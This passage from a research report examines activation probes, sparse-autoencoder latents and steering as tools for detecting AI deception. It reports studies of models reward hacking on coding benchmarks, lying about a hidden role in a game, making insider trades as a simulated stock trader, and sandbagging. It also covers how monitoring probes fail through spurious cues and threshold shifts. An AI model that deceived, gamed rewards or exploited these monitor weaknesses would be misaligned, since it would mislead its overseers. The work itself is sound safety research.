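There may be only a few real examples of a rare behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this case with spam and honesty tasks in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025). With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the two sets equal. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though too many synthetic examples made the probe worse.

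### What a probe on latents can repair

In the dictionary whose "deceptive statement" latent does not activate on lies about roles in games, a narrower latent activates on them instead. A probe that gives both latents a weight of 1 scores an ordinary lie at 1 + 0 and a lie in a game at 0 + 1, so the same threshold catches both. A probe can also add up the latents of a split concept in this way.

This works only if the training examples include lies in games and the probe keeps the narrower latent. The usual method keeps the latents whose average activity differs most between the two sets. If a fifth of the training lies occur in games, the narrower latent's average differs by 0.2, which may be enough for the probe to keep it. If only one in a hundred of the lies occurs in a game, the difference is 0.01, and many unrelated latents will probably rank higher.

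The performance of Mallagundla and Patel's topic monitor depended on how they selected latents. One of their detectors for Gemma 3 4B had an average F1 score of 87.4% across the seven topics when they picked latents by total activity, and 96.4% when they picked latents whose activity differed between topics. The gap was wider on text that the model generated itself, where the detector assigned 69% of tokens under the first rule, and 95% under the second, to a topic the user had asked about.

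A probe can also undo hedging. In the earlier example, an honest sentence with money at strength 4 scored 1 on the "deceptive statement" latent. If the probe also puts a weight of −0.25 on a separate money latent, the score returns to 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0. But small dictionaries, where hedging is worst, may not have the separate money latent this correction needs.

Wrong labels do no harm unless someone uses them to choose the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their effects on the output. These neurons were usually worse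 at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

If a concept leaves no trace in the latents' values z, no choice of weights can recover it. A poor reconstruction is less of a problem, because any linear probe on the rebuilt activation is also a linear probe on the latents:

w·x̂ = (W_decᵀ·w)·z + w·b_dec

A probe on all the latents can therefore fit its training examples at least as well as a probe on x̂. It can fit them better if a latent is active at the right times but points in the wrong direction.

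### What a probe on activations still inherits

A probe that reads x directly has no dictionary faults to repair. It still depends on the marks, the example texts and the layer.

Random marking errors are fairly easy to notice. If a share e of the marks in a balanced test set are wrong at random, the evaluator will observe:

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of labels are randomly wrong, even a perfect probe appears to score only 0.90. Systematic errors can leave the score unchanged. Suppose a labeler marks half-truths as honest, such as "your refund is on its way" when the chatbot has only opened a ticket. The probe learns to let half-truths through and still scores well on a test set labeled the same way. If half-truths make up 20% of deceptive replies, a probe with a perfect AUROC on these labels may have a true recall of no more than 80%.

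The labels used to train probes often come from another language model. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, trained probes to classify factual claims as true or false, using labels from Gemini 2.5 with web search. If Gemini misses a certain kind of false claim, the probes will probably learn to miss it too, and only a check against another source would reveal the error.

Kantamneni and colleagues found many doubtful labels in CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Classifiers trained on the original labels all had about the same accuracy when scored against the majority vote. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent did best, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then a probe on raw activations. A less flexible classifier may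 copy fewer labeling mistakes, but since overall accuracy was about the same, the single latent must have done worse on the other sentences.

The texts can also contain cues that happen to go with the marks. Suppose 90% of the deceptive training replies include an apology, but only 10% of the honest ones do. Deception shifts the activation by 1 along one direction, and an apology shifts it by 2 along a perpendicular direction. The difference in means is then 1 along the first direction and 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 along the second, which gives these scores:

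| Reply | Score | Share of its class in training | Share of its class in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no apology | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Honest, apology | 3.2 | 10% | 50% |
| Deceptive, no apology | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Deceptive, apology | 4.2 | 90% | 50% |

On data like the training set, the probe's AUROC is 0.99, and a threshold of 2 gives a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. If half of all live replies contain an apology, the AUROC falls to 0.75. At the same threshold, recall and the false positive rate are then both 50%, so a flagged reply is no more likely to be deceptive than an unflagged one.

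Logistic regression could avoid this mistake here, because the first direction alone separates the two classes. It is more likely to use a cue when the cue is easier to read than the concept. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets involved telling AI-written text from human text. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and a latent that responded mainly to punctuation achieved an AUROC of 0.82.

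Detectors can also rely on the order of the text. In Mallagundla and Patel's training data, every response covered its topics in the order the prompt requested. When they rearranged the passages, the F1 of one detector with access to the whole prompt fell by five percentage points. *Sandbagging is linearly separable in transformer activations*, a small experiment on detecting deliberate underperformance, reports false positive rates of 3.1%, 21.9% and 25.0% for probes on three models. The two worse probes performed poorly on prompts containing the word "sandbag", so they probably responded partly to the word itself.

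When the training examples are more varied, a single cue is less likely to predict the labels. Kramár and colleagues found that their Gemini probes needed both varied training data and a suitable architecture to generalise broadly.

The choice of layer affects both SAE probes and probes on raw activations, though perhaps it matters more for a probe that uses only a few latents. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* includes the objection that comparing the two at the same layer for every task is unfair. A few latents may capture the concept well at a different layer, while a probe on raw activations can combine many weak signals at the layer chosen. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where the raw-activation methods did best.

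### Whether a dictionary improves a probe

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probing methods on 113 datasets, with topics from front-page headlines to logical entailment. For each dataset they picked the method with the best validation score, first from five methods on raw activations and then from a list that also included probes on latents. This imitates a practitioner, who has to choose a method before seeing test results. With plenty of balanced data, a probe on latents had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but adding such probes to the list slightly lowered average test performance.

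They expected latents to help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, but found no average improvement in any of these conditions. Latents also didn't help on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant to the task raised the AUROC in two cases, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

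Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test at Google DeepMind in 2025, on requests with harmful intent. They trained probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, instructions meant to get a model to comply. Some of the harmless ones quoted harmful text but only asked for something like a word count. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

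A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No probe on a single latent could fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents were almost perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data. Training the dictionary further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the rebuilt activations. Their AUROC was lower than that of probes trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on the new data. On the new data, the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked wrongly rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. An evaluator who tested only familiar data would have missed almost all of this increase. Smith and colleagues conclude that the dictionary discards relevant information. The probe may also have relied more on cues because the reconstruction weakened the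 main signal.

Latents did help the researchers clean the training data. A latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, which helped the raw-activation probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found their full-stop cue again without using latents, by running a raw-activation probe over web text and looking at the tokens with the highest scores.

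The best evidence for dictionaries comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire trained probes on synthetic messages to protect customers' data, then tested them on real messages. Recall held up considerably better for probes on latents than for probes on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed the latent probes.

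Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, but it also reports findings that don't favour its tools. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the latent probe when predictions had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. In tests on English text alone, probes on latents did not beat probes on raw activations.

The choice of classifier may explain part of the difference. Goodfire's main raw-activation probe used XGBoost, which builds decision trees that split on one number at a time. That suits latents, where one number may stand for one concept, better than raw activations, where each concept spreads over many numbers. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, did better on real messages but still worse than the latent probe, so XGBoost can't be the whole explanation. Goodfire suggests several other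 explanations, including the Japanese text, a smaller dictionary than in most earlier work and a larger gap between training and test data.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also found an advantage for latents, with average F1 scores above 0.8 on tasks such as detecting toxic text. They added up each latent's activity over a whole text, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained a logistic regression on the results. Their raw-activation probe used only the last token, so the advantage could have come from the latents or from the extra tokens. Performance fell moderately when they trained on English and tested on other languages.

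Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much a comparison between latent probes and other probes can depend on which tokens each one reads. When both read only the last token, the latent probe did better on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when only the latent probe could use every token, and fell to 8.7% when both could.

Mallagundla and Patel gave the same detectors either latents or raw activations from the same ten layers. The best scores were close, and the detectors using raw activations transferred to generated text at least as well. The advantage of the dictionary's latents was that they allowed smaller detectors, with one type for Gemma 3 4B needing 2.1 million parameters instead of 20.7 million.

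| Test | Latents used | Raw-activation rival | Test data | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128, last token | Best of five methods, last token | Mostly similar to training data | Raw activations |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | Linear probe | New datasets and jailbreaks | Raw activations |
| Goodfire | All, each token | XGBoost and attention probes | Real messages after synthetic training | Latents |
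| Gallifant and colleagues | All, summed over tokens | Linear probe, last token | Similar data and other languages | Latents |
| Mallagundla and Patel | 150 at each of ten layers | The same detectors | Held-out text and the model's own replies | About equal |

An evaluator who can define a concept and illustrate it with examples should probably start with raw activations. Goodfire's own guide to SAEs, which Mallagundla and Patel cite, advises against using an SAE when the concept is known in advance. If the training data is synthetic or in several languages, the Rakuten result is a good reason to try latents too and compare the two on a sample of real conversations.

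### Monitors for reward hacking

Developers value probes on raw activations partly because they need little compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, while adding almost no compute.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, a harder target. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by finding the hidden tests. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of the runs it studied, across three open models and three benchmarks. It computed the probe's direction as the difference in means on simple synthetic code examples.

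To check what this direction represents, Goodfire looked for the web texts that activated it most. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Such texts suggest that the direction tracks more than a coding habit, but they only describe cheating and aren't examples of it. A direction that represents the topic of cheating would pass the same check, and it might raise an alarm when an honest model discusses a loophole and decides not to use it. An evaluator could test for this by running the probe on transcripts where the model does that.

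The synthetic examples could also leave out some kinds of hack. A model that copies a memorised solution may produce ordinary-looking code, without the signs that a simple example of cheating would contain. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when they read the model's written reasoning. When only the probe flags a run, the run needs an independent check, because the flag may be a false alarm.

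Because hacking is so common in these runs, most alarms can be real even at a fairly high false positive rate. This would no longer hold if developers made hacking rare.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

At a fixed threshold, the false positive rate changes whenever the scores of harmless text change. Suppose harmless replies in the validation set have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and deceptive replies average 2 with the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. In live use, longer conversations or a new topic might move all the scores, honest and deceptive alike:

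| Shift in all scores | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% |
| +0.5 | 0.92 | 3.4% | 57% |
| +1 | 0.92 | 9.2% | 75% |

The shift doesn't change the AUROC because it leaves the ranking intact. But among 99,900 harmless transcripts, a shift of +1 would raise the number of false alarms from 999 to about 9,200. A shift of −0.5 would look like an improvement because there would be fewer alarms to read, but recall would fall by almost half.

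Even without a shift, a probe with a good AUROC can have low recall at a strict threshold. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports an average AUROC above 0.91 for its best probes across several test datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught about 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while a prompted 70-billion-parameter model caught about 55%. The post recommends using probes as a first filter before a check that takes more compute.

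New topics cause a further problem if the monitor has no way to reject them. Mallagundla and Patel's detectors couldn't do this, so they mostly labelled jokes and small talk as general news. For one detector, the share of tokens labelled general news that were labelled correctly fell from 84% to 61%. Another detector was about as confident on the inserted passages as on real ones, so raising its confidence threshold wouldn't have removed the errors.

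The evaluator can reset the threshold using recent live replies that she believes are harmless. This corrects the false positive rate, but she still needs recent examples of deception to measure recall. She also has to check the sample for lies that nobody has noticed. If 1% of the sample is unnoticed lies and they score highest, a threshold that flags 0.1% of the sample will catch only a tenth of them.

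## What steering can and cannot confirm about a label

A label or a probe tells an evaluator when a latent is active, but not what the latent does in the model. To find out, she can steer with it, which changes the activation h at each token to:

h′ = h + c·ŵ

The latent's decoder direction ŵ has length 1, so the coefficient c sets the size and sign of the change steering makes. If strengthening the "false assurances" latent makes the refund chatbot promise payments it never made, people usually infer that the label is right.

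### Other explanations for a change

The false promises could have other causes. A large push may damage the model generally, so it loses track of the conversation and makes all kinds of errors. Or the latent may promote a related concept, such as reassurance, which would lead the chatbot to make more promises, some of which happen to be false. The effect may also depend on the size of the push, and half or twice the coefficient may produce a different behaviour.

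### Other explanations for no change

If steering a latent doesn't change the model's output, the latent's label may still be correct. The coefficient may be too small or have the wrong sign, other latents may compensate for a suppressed one, or the model may recover from the steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used latents to steer models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly broke off and started again while the steering was still active. Setting 26 latents to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%.

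A latent may also detect a concept without causing it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that for small pushes, the change in the probability of a concept's words is approximately a product:

change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity measures how much a push along the direction changes the model's next-token scores. Alignment is the correlation between the words the push promotes and the words that express the concept. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability the model already gives to the words that express the concept. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.03 when q is 0.001, so the same push has about a sixteenth of the effect when q is 0.001.

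Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. All three factors vary with context. If the evaluator steers the "false assurances" latent during a conversation about gardening, the chatbot is very unlikely to mention a payment, so even a correctly labelled latent may seem to do nothing.

### One latent at several coefficients

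Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) point out in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers usually check a label by steering one latent at one coefficient. They instead steered with single latents, sets of latents and random directions, each over a range of coefficients, in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose latents that were more active when a model answered open questions such as "What fascinates you?" than when it gave practical instructions.

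One Qwen latent had the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen collected 96 answers at each coefficient to questions such as "Are you sentient?". They counted an answer as intact if it repeated no five-word sequence and had enough variety in its vocabulary:

| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by the standard check | Intact answers |
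|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3% | 10% | 29% |
| −500 | 73% | 0% | 90% |
| 0 | 88% | 0% | 93% |
| +500 | 34% | 0% | 13% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

An evaluator who tested only −1000 would have seen the disclaimers almost vanish and concluded that the label was right. But disclaimers also became rarer at +500, which should not happen when a disclaimer latent is strengthened. The model instead described itself as deep in contemplation. Only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, so these descriptions were partly a result of the model's output breaking down.

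The result was cleaner in Gemma. Steering a similar latent to −200 raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%, and 89% of the answers were intact. The share with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as the label predicts when the latent is weakened, and most answers used the "we" voice and included a disclaimer. The Gemma label therefore seems incomplete rather than wrong.

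Nobody knows how common such switches are. A screen of 50 Qwen latents flagged one further candidate, but steering with it produced answers that were repeated words separated by commas. Qwen's text was already repetitive at the coefficients where its style changed, so the screen had little chance of finding a clean switch.

### Three latents suppressed together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen latents at once, labeled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. At −500, suppressing any one of them left practical tasks intact. Suppressing all three produced recipes with normal headings but invented codes in place of ingredients and quantities. A strict check for such codes flagged 7 of 72 completions.

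The joint push was also larger. The three directions add up to a vector of length 1.91, so a coefficient of 500 gives a push of about 955. A fair comparison therefore needs a single latent or a random direction at about 1000. In this test, all three kinds of push changed the activation's length and angle by similar amounts:

| Push | Completions with invented codes |
|---|---|
| Three latents at −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
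| One latent at −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five unrelated sets of three latents at −500 | 0 of 360 |

So the size of the push alone can't explain the codes. But the random directions also damaged the text, reducing lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total) to 65% of normal, compared with 56% for the three latents. The unrelated sets damaged it too, and the standard check flagged between 8% and 54% of their completions. The experiment identifies a particular kind of damage, but from only seven completions, four of them from the recipe prompt.

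An evaluator who suppresses one latent and sees no change in the model's behavior can't conclude that the model doesn't use that latent. If she suppresses several "deception" latents and the model stops lying, she should check whether it can still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe.

The random-direction result held in all three models. In Gemma, strengthening three latents broke 58% of practical answers, while random pushes of equal size broke 1.7%. In Llama, suppressing three latents broke 21%, and random pushes broke none.

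The evidence that steering several latents has more effect than steering one is less clear. In Gemma, steering one latent at the same coefficient broke no practical answers. Doubling the coefficient made the push slightly larger than the joint push and broke 39%. In Llama, steering one latent with a push of similar size to the joint push broke 12.5% and reduced lexical diversity as much as steering three did, so the size of the push explains most of the difference there. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened the Llama latents instead, diversity fell to 42% of normal with three latents and 79% with one.

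### Damage that standard checks miss

The standard check in these experiments flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains 21 identical characters in a row. It doesn't detect repeated phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened the three Qwen latents at +500, philosophical words appeared in 32 of 36 practical answers. The check flagged none of them, but lexical diversity had fallen to 35% of normal and no answer was intact. An evaluator who counted philosophical words and ran the standard check would have reported that the steering worked.

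Another common check measures how well the unsteered model predicts the steered text. It can favour broken text because repetition is easy to predict. The loss on the comma-separated words was only 1.3 times the normal level, compared with 6.8 times for the contemplative answers.

Steering doesn't always cause such damage. Strengthening one Llama latent made its vocabulary appear in 50% to 80% of practical answers, depending on the task. Lexical diversity stayed slightly above normal, and 83% of the answers were intact.

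### Steering with latents and with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and producing 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. To score steering, a language model rated whether each text contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
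|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include a concept worked much better than any of these steering methods. The linear probe was among the best detectors but the worst at steering. Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

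Selecting latents more carefully can improve steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, kept only latents that raised the probability of their associated words in a quick test. With the strictest filter, the steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, though a strict filter leaves fewer concepts to steer. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is larger because it uses Wu and colleagues' lower scores as the baseline.

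In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the topic tags, such as "baseball", that people put on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, steering performed almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

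Arad and colleagues also measured how often the same latent both responds to words in the input and promotes them in the output. They sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each an input score and an output score. The input score is high if a latent is active on the words associated with its direction, and the output score is high if strengthening the latent makes the model produce those words. Most latents had at least one score near zero. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. One latent that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but almost no output score, and strengthening it a lot just made the model repeat "school". These scores are based on particular words, so they may not capture how well a latent detects something as abstract as deception.

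Label quality also predicts steering performance only weakly. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between label scores and steering scores. In about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the better label score also had the better steering score. The correlation disappeared among the latents selected for the strongest effects on the model's predictions.

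Jørgensen and Hansen provide evidence on the other side. When they dropped their test of a latent's effect on the output and selected latents by detection alone, steering became only modestly worse. But they kept just the 50 best matches per forum, and their concepts were topics. Text about baseball shares many words with the output of a model steered towards baseball, but this needn't be true of deception.

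The best directions for detection and steering can differ even without an SAE. Suppose deceptive replies differ from honest ones by 1 unit along one dimension of the activations and 2 along another. The independent noise has a variance of 0.1 along the first and 4 along the second. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance:

w = (1 / 0.1, 2 / 4) = (10, 0.5)

This probe has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.81 for the difference in means, which is (1, 2). But it gives the first dimension 20 times as much weight as the second, even though the replies differ more along the second. Pushing an activation along w therefore doesn't make it look much like that of a deceptive reply.

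Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes. They adjusted each push to have the same side effect on neutral text, so that no direction could steer better just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was.

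Two other 2026 papers found similar gaps between reading a signal and steering with it. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which studies conflicting instructions, found that the direction that best separated the cases in Llama-3.1-8B wasn't the best one for steering. *Representation Without Control* found a readable signal in Gemma for whether an earlier gain or loss had become final, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's risk-taking.

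Shafran and Geva narrowed the gap between detection and steering by restricting probes to directions that strongly affect the model's output. This improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

A latent may clearly affect behaviour without having a single effect that a label could name. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed nine Gemma latents during a task that required matching words to labels given in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18%, whereas removing equally active sets of other latents left it at 94% on average. But when they removed individual latents in different contexts, the effects rarely had a consistent direction. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word promotes whichever word the prompt contains.

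### Using a steering result

Monitoring and control require different evidence. In the toy audit described earlier, some latents could steer a concept but were never active when that concept was present, so even a clear steering result can't replace a test of recall.

| Steering result | What it means for monitoring | What it means for control |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled behaviour appears, the text stays intact, and equal random pushes don't produce it | The label has causal support, but recall and false positives still need testing on real cases | The latent works at the tested coefficients on similar prompts |
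| The behaviour appears, but so does general damage | The result gives little support to the label | This coefficient is unsuitable, though a smaller one may work |
| A different behaviour appears at another coefficient | The label may be incomplete, so the evaluator should look for other texts that activate the latent | The latent is safe to use only within a tested range |
| Nothing changes | The latent may still be a good detector | The latent doesn't work alone in these conditions, but other coefficients, prompts or sets of latents might |

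## Claims about detecting deception

An evaluator testing a deception monitor needs a model that deceives someone and a way to know when it does. Researchers have tried to get both from games, staged scenarios and specially trained models, with conflicting results. Two 2025 studies steered the same model with deception latents and drew very different conclusions. A group at Google DeepMind doubts that anyone has good enough examples to test a detector properly.

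### A game that rewards lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts a party game in which players hide which side they are on. The model receives a scripted transcript of five rounds and must give a speech in the sixth. The model plays the secret leader of the Fascists and wins at once if the other players elect it president. They have just demanded to know if it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them. The speeches are easy to mark because a model that claims to be a Liberal is lying.

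All 38 models lied at least once, but this is weak evidence of how often each one lies, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30 and DeLeeuw and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A model that lies in 20% of games has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten games. If a model lied in both of two trials, its true rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence, whereas if it lied in all of 30 trials, the rate would be above 90%. The lowest rate in the paper is 20%, for Grok 3, which is listed as lying in 2 of 10 trials. But according to a note elsewhere in the paper, only 2 of 10 Grok trials remain after an account closed, so the paper may have counted eight missing trials as honest ones.

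The prompt also instructs the model to play ruthlessly to win. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. The exact rate of lying matters less for testing a monitor, since the model lies often in the game.

### Labelled latents during the lies

To see whether labelled latents would catch these lies, the researchers searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". They then checked which of the matching latents were active during lies. One, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. Four others were dormant in most examples:

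- deception and betrayal
- falsehoods in political speech
- deception and manipulation
- misinformation in news contexts

An evaluator who relied on those four latents would have missed most of the lies. The error could have arisen at several stages of the chain. The last latent is labeled as tracking news, which is unrelated to the game, so if the label is right, that latent should be inactive. The others may track cue words that a confident liar doesn't need to use. A narrower latent that the search didn't find could also have been active.

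The paper gives no counts or thresholds for these results, so we can't calculate the recall of any latent. It also has no comparison with honest speeches. The "secrecy" latent may well be active on those too, because the whole game is about hidden roles. Some of the examples were existing transcripts in which another model, GPT-4, lied about insider trading. Gemma only read those lies, so we wouldn't expect a latent that tracks Gemma's own deception to be active on them.

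The choice of which tokens to analyze can also affect the result. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* reports 43 latents whose activity differed between concealing and confessing replies in a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. The difference disappeared when the analysis covered the whole conversation instead of the reply alone. An evaluator who averages a latent's activity over a long game transcript could miss a signal present only in the final speech.

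### Steering that did not stop the lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues next tried to prevent the lying in Llama 3.3 70B, using a steering dashboard from Goodfire. They replaced the Fascists and Liberals with slugs and snails to keep politics out of the game. They then steered more than 100 latents with labels about deception, lying, scheming, identity and similar topics, using coefficients of −1 and +1, the ends of the dashboard's scale. The model, whose role was leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. Suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the dashboard worked for at least one simple topic.

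An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie but left the text badly incoherent. Maximising a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Maximising another labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly, which is some evidence that this latent affects deception.

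The paper doesn't report how many times the researchers ran each setting. Suppose the model always lies without steering and lies 70% of the time with it. Three steered runs would still all produce lies 34% of the time, so steering would seem to have no effect. DeLeeuw and colleagues also point out that the latents behind the lies may be the same ones the model needs to play the game. If so, steering that disrupts the game could also have removed the lie without anyone being able to tell.

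### Insider trading without labels

The paper's more encouraging result comes from unlabeled latents. The researchers gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that tempt an AI stock trader to use inside information. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found a trade but didn't make it, or refused. They then compared each latent's average activity when the model traded and when it refused. A t-SNE plot, which tries to place similar responses close together on a flat map, showed visible clusters for the two groups. Heatmaps of the latents with the largest differences also showed a clear contrast.

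The comparison, though, is between trading and refusing, not between lying and telling the truth, so a model that made the trade and openly admitted it would count as "deceptive". In a second, smaller Llama model, the top latents have labels such as quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, which fits this reading. A response that places an order will contain a quantity, so these latents could separate the two groups without carrying any information about honesty.

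The researchers also did not test the separation on new prompts, so there is no AUROC or recall to report. The heatmaps show latents chosen from about 65,000 candidates for their large differences. Even if every candidate were pure noise, about four would differ by at least four standard errors. The paper also cites a compressed Llama 3.1 70B and a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. If the researchers used those versions, they applied the dictionary to activations unlike those in its training data.

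### The same latents and claims of consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, also steered Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire, to test whether models' claims of subjective experience were role-play. They had found that models from three companies often make these claims when prompted to focus on their own focusing. If the claims were role-play, strengthening latents for deception and role-play should make them more common.

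Berg and colleagues asked a model whether it was conscious while they suppressed or amplified one or more of six latents. DeLeeuw and colleagues had also tested one of the six, labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". Suppressing any one latent made the model almost always answer yes, and amplifying one made that answer much less common. When Berg and colleagues steered with two to four latents at once, the model answered yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the latents and 16% of 50 trials when they amplified them.

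The pushes also changed the model's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of them truthfully when the latents were suppressed and 20% when they were amplified. Berg and colleagues conclude that the latents control whether the model reports experience, and suggest that they may track honesty in general. They do not claim that the model is conscious.

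| | DeLeeuw and colleagues | Berg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | More than 100, mostly one at a time | Six, singly or two to four at once |
| Coefficients | −1 and +1 | −0.6 to +0.6 |
| Outcome measured | A lie about a role in a game | Answers about consciousness, and TruthfulQA |
| Result | Lies at both −1 and +1, with a few exceptions | Large differences between suppression and amplification |
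| Trials | Not reported for steering | 10 per setting for single latents, 50 per direction for sets |
| Comparisons | Banana latents and an unsteered example | Other prompts and other kinds of content |
| Random latents | None | None |

Berg and colleagues ran other controls. They repeated the steering after three different prompts, with 20 trials per condition, and the model never claimed to have experiences, whether the latents were suppressed or amplified. They also requested violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content to test whether steering the latents simply weakens the model's safety training. Most average scores stayed close to 1 on scales from 1 to 5, but amplification raised toxicity from 1.00 to 2.05 and political bias from 1.35 to 1.90.

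These controls show that the effect depends on the prompt, but not whether it depends on the deception latents, because no run used any others. Comparing against other latents is especially important when steering with sets of them. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 study of steering with many latents at once, contrasts its result with earlier work in which random sets cancelled out the apparent effect. Neither steering result seems to have been independently replicated.

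### Why the two studies might disagree

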